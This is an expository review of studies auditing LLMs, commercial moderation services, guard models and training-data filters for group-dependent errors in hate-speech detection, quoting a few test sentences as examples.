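Wenchang Wang and Yue Song ran a much more controlled test for *Same Sentence, Different Construct*. On 24 and 25 September 2026, they gave HateCheck's 3,728 test sentences to four language models from Chinese companies: DeepSeek Flash, GLM-5.3-Flash, Hy4 Preview and MiniMax M3.1 Flash. The prompt asked for a label, a confidence score and a brief reason, but did not define hate speech. All four models did well, with balanced accuracy (the average of accuracy on hateful sentences and accuracy on harmless ones) between 0.953 and 0.966.

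To look for differences between groups, Wang and Song used the 421 templates that come in identical versions for all seven of HateCheck's groups. Of these, 325 are hateful and 96 are harmless. Their measure is

excess error for a group = average over templates of (error on that group − average error on the other six)

where an error counts as 1 and a correct answer as 0. Suppose a model misses a hateful sentence when it names women or immigrants but catches the other five versions. That template contributes 1 − 1/6 = 0.83 to the average for women and 0 − 2/6 = −0.33 to the average for Muslims. Every group has the same sentences, so no group can look worse just because its sentences are harder.

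Like Dixon and colleagues' equality differences, the measure can't show an error rate that is equally high for every group.

The table shows the results for the hateful templates:

| Model | Templates where the label changed with the group | Excess misses for women (percentage points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hy4 | 10.5% | 8.3 | 5.4 to 11.2 |
| DeepSeek | 6.2% | 4.4 | 2.3 to 6.6 |
| GLM | 2.2% | 1.6 | 0.4 to 3.1 |
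| MiniMax | 0.9% | 0.6 | −0.1 to 1.5 |

Hy4 missed 32 hateful sentences about women, or about 10% of the templates, compared with an average of roughly 1.5% for the other groups. Its miss rate was also 2.9 points higher for sentences about immigrants. No other group had a significantly higher miss rate in any model.

Even Hy4's gap hardly shows in its overall score, because it lowers balanced accuracy by only about 0.6 points.

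The intervals are probably too narrow, because the calculation treats each template as separate evidence, while Hy4 tended to miss a sentence and its misspelled version together. Nine of its 32 misses were sentences with altered spelling. Chance is still an unlikely explanation, because three of the four models had a significant gap in the same direction, and HateCheck found a similar weakness in older classifiers.

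### The reasons the models gave

Hy4 labeled "I really can't stand women like you" non-hateful, explaining that it expressed personal dislike of a specific individual. When the sentence was about trans people, Hy4 called it hate speech against them as a group.

Wang and Song used a program to search the models' explanations for wording that appealed to a group's protected status, and for wording that described the sentence as a personal matter or denied that it attacked a group. In 30 templates, Hy4 missed the version about women but caught versions about other groups. In 22 of these, it described the sentence about women as a personal matter or denied that it attacked a group, but appealed to protected status for at least one other group. The same contrast appeared in 9 of DeepSeek's 16 templates and 4 of GLM's 6.

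Wang and Song conclude that the models apply a different concept of hate speech to women. The explanations fit that conclusion, but some of the contrast is automatic, because a model that answers "non-hateful" has to give a reason, and the obvious one is that the sentence doesn't attack a group. Such denials also appeared in 60% of Hy4's explanations for the sentences it missed about immigrants, compared with 73% for women. A model's stated reason may not be what produced its answer, so Wang and Song treat the explanations as stated criteria rather than causes.

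Some of the sentences also aren't quite equivalent. "Woman" is the ordinary word for an individual adult, while "trans person" draws attention to the person's group. A threat to murder "that woman" is therefore weaker evidence of hatred towards women than the same threat to "that trans person" is of hatred towards trans people. GLM treated the first as frustration with an individual and the second as hate speech, although HateCheck labels both hateful. But this difference can't explain why Hy4 missed "Women are just so sickening", which is about women in general.

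Wang and Song repeated the test with a prompt that included HateCheck's definition of hate speech, which lists sex among the protected characteristics. The excess for women fell from 8.3 to 6.7 points for Hy4 and from 4.4 to 2.6 points for DeepSeek. Neither change was statistically significant, but the definition may still have helped, since either result is consistent with a true reduction of up to about 4 points.

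The definition also made Hy4 worse at detecting hate against immigrants. It mentions national or ethnic origin but not immigration status, and Hy4's excess misses for immigrants rose from 2.9 to 6.7 points. Hy4 missed 13 sentences it had previously caught, giving the reason that the definition did not list immigrants. HateCheck still counts immigrants as a protected group, so Hy4 applied the definition more literally than its writers did.

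### Harmless sentences and reclaimed slurs

GLM flagged 10.4% of HateCheck's harmless sentences about Black people and no more than 3.6% of those about any other group. This difference may partly reflect the test sentences rather than a bias against mentions of Black people. Of GLM's 13 false positives for Black people, 8 were sentences with reclaimed slurs, which members of a group use for themselves, and HateCheck includes such sentences for only some groups.

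On the 96 harmless templates with identical wording, GLM's excess false positive rate for Black people was 3.6 percentage points (interval 0.2 to 7.8), a difference of three or four sentences. Most of the other differences in false positives also shrank towards zero once the wording was the same.

Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, point out that the four systems in the original HateCheck study correctly classified only about 18% to 40% of the reclaimed slurs as non-hateful, but almost all of the harmless profanity. They think this is because training data contains plenty of swearing for emphasis and few slurs used in solidarity.

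Two other kinds of error in Wang and Song's results had little to do with the group a sentence named. MiniMax flagged 27 of the 173 sentences that quote hate speech in order to challenge it, and these errors were spread evenly across the groups. All four models misclassified the same 26 sentences, nearly ten times as many shared errors as would be expected if their errors were independent. Of these sentences, 24 targeted an individual or an unprotected group, as in "You are human garbage". HateCheck labels such abuse non-hateful, so the models' working definition of hate speech was broader than the benchmark's.

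Like other template tests, this one uses short, artificial sentences, and the models might make different errors on real posts. HateCheck has also been public for years, so its sentences may be in the training data, which would inflate the models' accuracy. Wang and Song tested no models from Western companies.

### Commercial services

Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Moderation*, sent about five million queries to five commercial services between March and August 2024. They used four datasets, each with about equal numbers of hateful and harmless texts. The table shows the results for two of them. ToxiGen consists of sentences written by a language model, in which the hate is mostly implicit, and HateXplain consists of posts by real users.

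| Service | ToxiGen: harmless flagged | ToxiGen: hateful missed | HateXplain: harmless flagged | HateXplain: hateful missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Comprehend | 7.2% | 51.9% | 44.2% | 20.0% |
| Google Natural Language | 39.1% | 35.5% | 76.8% | 4.0% |
| Microsoft Content Moderator | 16.4% | 63.9% | 61.2% | 10.3% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 5.6% | 33.2% | 41.1% | 8.9% |
| Perspective | 1.2% | 75.4% | 42.3% | 20.6% |

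(OpenAI's published accuracy on ToxiGen implies that it missed about 54% of the hateful sentences, not 33%.)

Perspective flagged about 1% of the harmless texts in one dataset and 42% in the other, so a service's false positive rate is hard to interpret without knowing which texts it was measured on. Errors also varied by group. Half of ToxiGen's 400 sentences about Jewish people were harmless, but Google flagged 385 of the 400.

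To isolate the effect of group names, Hartmann and colleagues compared sentences naming a marginalized group with copies naming the corresponding dominant group. They used 25,738 pairs based on Dixon and colleagues' templates and 9,190 based on HateXplain posts. Names for LGBTQ people raised the hate score in every service. "Gay" raised it by 0.24 on average, compared with 0.05 for the broader LGBTQ label. The effects for women and Black people were small, and names for Latino people usually produced lower scores than "white" did. OpenAI's service seemed the least biased overall.

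The name mattered more in harmless sentences than in hateful ones. Scores can't exceed 1, so the name can't add much when an insult has already pushed the score close to 1.

The researchers also sorted a sample of false positives by hand, using SHAP to see which words had raised each score. Neutral sentences in which only the identity term stood out made up 27% of the assigned causes for Microsoft, 20% for Amazon, 18% for Google, 15% for OpenAI and 6% for Perspective. Other causes included slurs, dialect and counter speech. Identity terms therefore explain some of the errors, though they also appeared in many sentences sorted under other causes. The split is approximate because SHAP was unreliable in Balkır and colleagues' tests and the coders saw its results while sorting.

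Outsiders cannot check whether these companies' training data associates identity terms with hateful labels, but the association is still present in public data. In HateXplain, 85% of the posts containing the neutral group names from the swap test were labeled hateful.

In *Model-Dependent Moderation*, Fasching and Lelkes (2025) compared seven systems: the OpenAI and Mistral moderation services, Perspective, and the language models Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Mistral Large and DeepSeek V3. They built about 1.3 million sentences by combining the names of 125 groups with hateful, positive and neutral phrases.

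Most of the systems gave positive sentences without slurs an average hate score below 0.02, while Mistral's service and Perspective averaged about 0.1. Mistral's service scored positive sentences about members of the Ku Klux Klan above 0.99, and OpenAI's scored them at 0.03. Fasching and Lelkes infer that Mistral's service and Perspective treat a group's name as a primary signal of hate. This is reasonable, but praise for the Klan could itself be hateful, and "stupid people", which got Perspective's highest score (0.60), is itself an insult. These examples don't show that either service treats protected groups unfairly.

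The language models in this study gave both a score and a yes-or-no answer. The score at which the answer changed to "hate speech" differed between groups, so a model could give the same score to two sentences about different groups but flag only one. The services from OpenAI and Mistral appeared to use fixed cutoffs of about 0.40 and 0.63.

A service that looks for several kinds of harm can also associate different groups with different harms. *Identity-related Speech Suppression in Generative AI Content Moderation* (Proebsting, Anigboro and colleagues, 2025) found that five services wrongly suppressed identity-related speech more often than other speech. The services were more likely to flag content about disability for self-harm or health reasons, and non-Christian content as violent or hateful.

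### Perspective API's record

Jigsaw will shut down Perspective after 31 December 2026. Jigsaw stopped accepting usage requests in February and isn't helping users move to another service. At its peak, Perspective handled 500 million requests a day. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) found 241 papers that use or study it.

Its errors on identity terms seem to have become less common since Dixon and colleagues described them. A retrained version did much better on sentences containing "homosexual", and in *Lost in Moderation* it had the smallest share of false positives attributed to an identity term in a neutral sentence. But "gay" still contributed more than any other word to its false positives on HateXplain.

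Outsiders can't determine what caused the improvement, because Jigsaw retrained the model without numbering its versions and didn't document who had labeled its data. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* describes a case in which researchers rescored a widely used set of prompts with a later version, and the number labeled toxic fell by roughly half. About 10,000 prompts changed from toxic to non-toxic, and 232 changed in the other direction. A score from 2018, such as the 0.87 for "that arab killed the plants", therefore doesn't show how the current model, which Jigsaw is about to retire, would score the same sentence.

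That paper preserves Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets. Others can study Perspective's errors on those texts, but a new swap test would need scores for new sentences, which will be unavailable after the shutdown.

The association could persist in other tools. Detoxify, the most widely used open alternative, was trained on datasets from Jigsaw's public competitions, and its documentation warns of bias against vulnerable minorities.

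### Guard models and filters on web text

Guard models are language models trained to decide whether a prompt or an answer is safe. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) tested three guard models (Llama Guard 3, MD-Judge and Alibaba's Qwen3Guard) and four filters that developers use to clean training data. Two of the filters were word lists and two were classifiers. The test sentences came from Common Crawl, a large public collection of web pages.

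The table shows the share of sentences each system flagged, by the group mentioned:

| System | Cisgender people | Transgender people | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List of sexual words | 48.5% | 76.8% | 47.3% | 61.4% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 21.5% | 38.1% | 19.4% | 30.1% |
| MD-Judge | 33.0% | 48.1% | 31.3% | 43.3% |
| Qwen3Guard | 43.6% | 68.3% | 42.1% | 56.5% |

Stranisci and colleagues conclude that these systems over-flag mentions of trans people and women. The differences are large, but the groups' names may not have caused them. The rates cover only sentences that at least one of the four filters had already flagged, and the sentences differed between groups. If a filter caught the sentences about women mainly for sexual words, the guard models would flag more of them too, because they also look for sexual content.

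The results for Central Americans suggest that this happened. The list of sexual words flagged 99.3% of the sentences mentioning them and Qwen3Guard flagged 98.7%, but a toxicity classifier trained on Jigsaw's data flagged only 8.1%. Sexual advertising, which appears among the study's examples, would likely produce this pattern. Swapping the group names in the same sentences would show how much the names themselves add to the flagging rate.

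Two linguistics students also judged 500 of the sentences. They would have kept 91.3% of those the guard models flagged and 88.5% of those the filters flagged. This is some evidence of over-flagging, but the researchers had deliberately included many sentences on which the systems disagreed. The students were also deciding whether to remove a text from a collection, whereas guard models classify messages as safe or unsafe.

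Guard models don't work equally well in every language. Sabadin and colleagues tested five open systems, including two guard models, in eleven languages and compared them with individual native speakers. The systems did worse than the speakers at separating hateful sentences from similar harmless ones in 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language. More capable systems did better in nine languages, but stayed close to chance in Arabic and in Hindi written in Latin letters. A system that flags nothing in a language has no false positives there, so the researchers warn that an audit reporting only false positives can make the language a system understands worst seem the most fairly treated.

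### Effects on other models' training data

Developers also use toxicity classifiers and word lists to remove text before training a language model. If a filter treats "gay" as toxic, the training data will contain fewer ordinary sentences about gay people. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* notes that Google and DeepMind have reported filtering training text with Perspective, and that 29 of the papers it surveyed used Perspective this way.

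Stranisci and colleagues cite 2021 work by Xu and colleagues as early evidence that filtering by identity markers can make a model perform worse for the affected community. In their own, more recent audit, some filters flagged a harmless description of two film characters, a lesbian and a Black drag queen, that the students would have kept. The audit also included the list of sexual words that developers used to clean the training data for T5, a well-known language model.

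Stranisci and colleagues did not train a model on the filtered text, so they can't say how much the losses matter. They cite a 2024 study which found that toxicity filtering makes a model produce less unsafe text but lowers its scores on other tasks. To find out whether some groups lose more than others, researchers would have to train one model on filtered text and another on an equal amount of unfiltered text, then compare how well the models handle writing by and about each group.

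Using the same classifier to filter a model's training data and to evaluate the model can hide the classifier's bias against identity terms. Suppose the classifier gives high toxicity scores to harmless sentences about gay people. Filtering removes those sentences, so the model mentions gay people less often, and the classifier then rates the model's output as less toxic. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* argues that using Perspective for both tasks created this kind of circularity, but doesn't measure how large the effect was.

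### Why the audits disagree

The audits seem to contradict one another about women:

| Audit | Women compared with | Texts | Result for women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and Song | six other targeted groups | identical hateful sentences | two models missed clearly more hate |
| *Lost in Moderation* | men | sentences with the names swapped | slightly higher hate scores |
| Stranisci and colleagues | men | different sentences, already flagged by a filter | flagged more often |

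All three results can be true of a single system. Suppose "women" raises a hate score a little and "Muslims" raises it a lot. Harmless sentences about women will then score higher than those about men, and hateful sentences about women will be easier to miss than those about Muslims.

The choice of comparison also affects the conclusion about false positives. Wang and Song compared marginalized groups with one another, so a bias against all seven would not show up in their measure. *Lost in Moderation* compared marginalized groups with dominant ones and found that most names for marginalized groups raised the score. Wang and Song's models were also two years newer than the services tested in *Lost in Moderation*. Still, GLM flagged no more than 3.6% of the harmless sentences about any group except Black people, so any bias that the other six share must be small in that model. These low rates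 are good evidence that some newer models can handle short, harmless sentences about these groups.

In *Lost in Moderation*, Google's service had very high false positive rates on texts about Muslims, yet replacing the word for Muslims with a dominant group's name changed the score little. The researchers suggest that related words such as "Islam" caused the false positives. Alternatively, the service may also react to the names of other religions. "Christians" and "mormon" were among the words that contributed most to its false positives, so replacing one such name with another might not change the score much.

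Differences in test design can't explain all the variation between systems, because scores varied even when Fasching and Lelkes gave every system the same sentences. Average scores for the hateful sentences ranged from 0.51 for Perspective to 0.94 for Mistral's service. Some of this variation arises because each system assigns scores on its own scale, but the gaps between target groups also differed. OpenAI's service scored hateful sentences about Christians 0.40 higher than the same sentences about "woke people", compared with a gap of 0.08 for Perspective.
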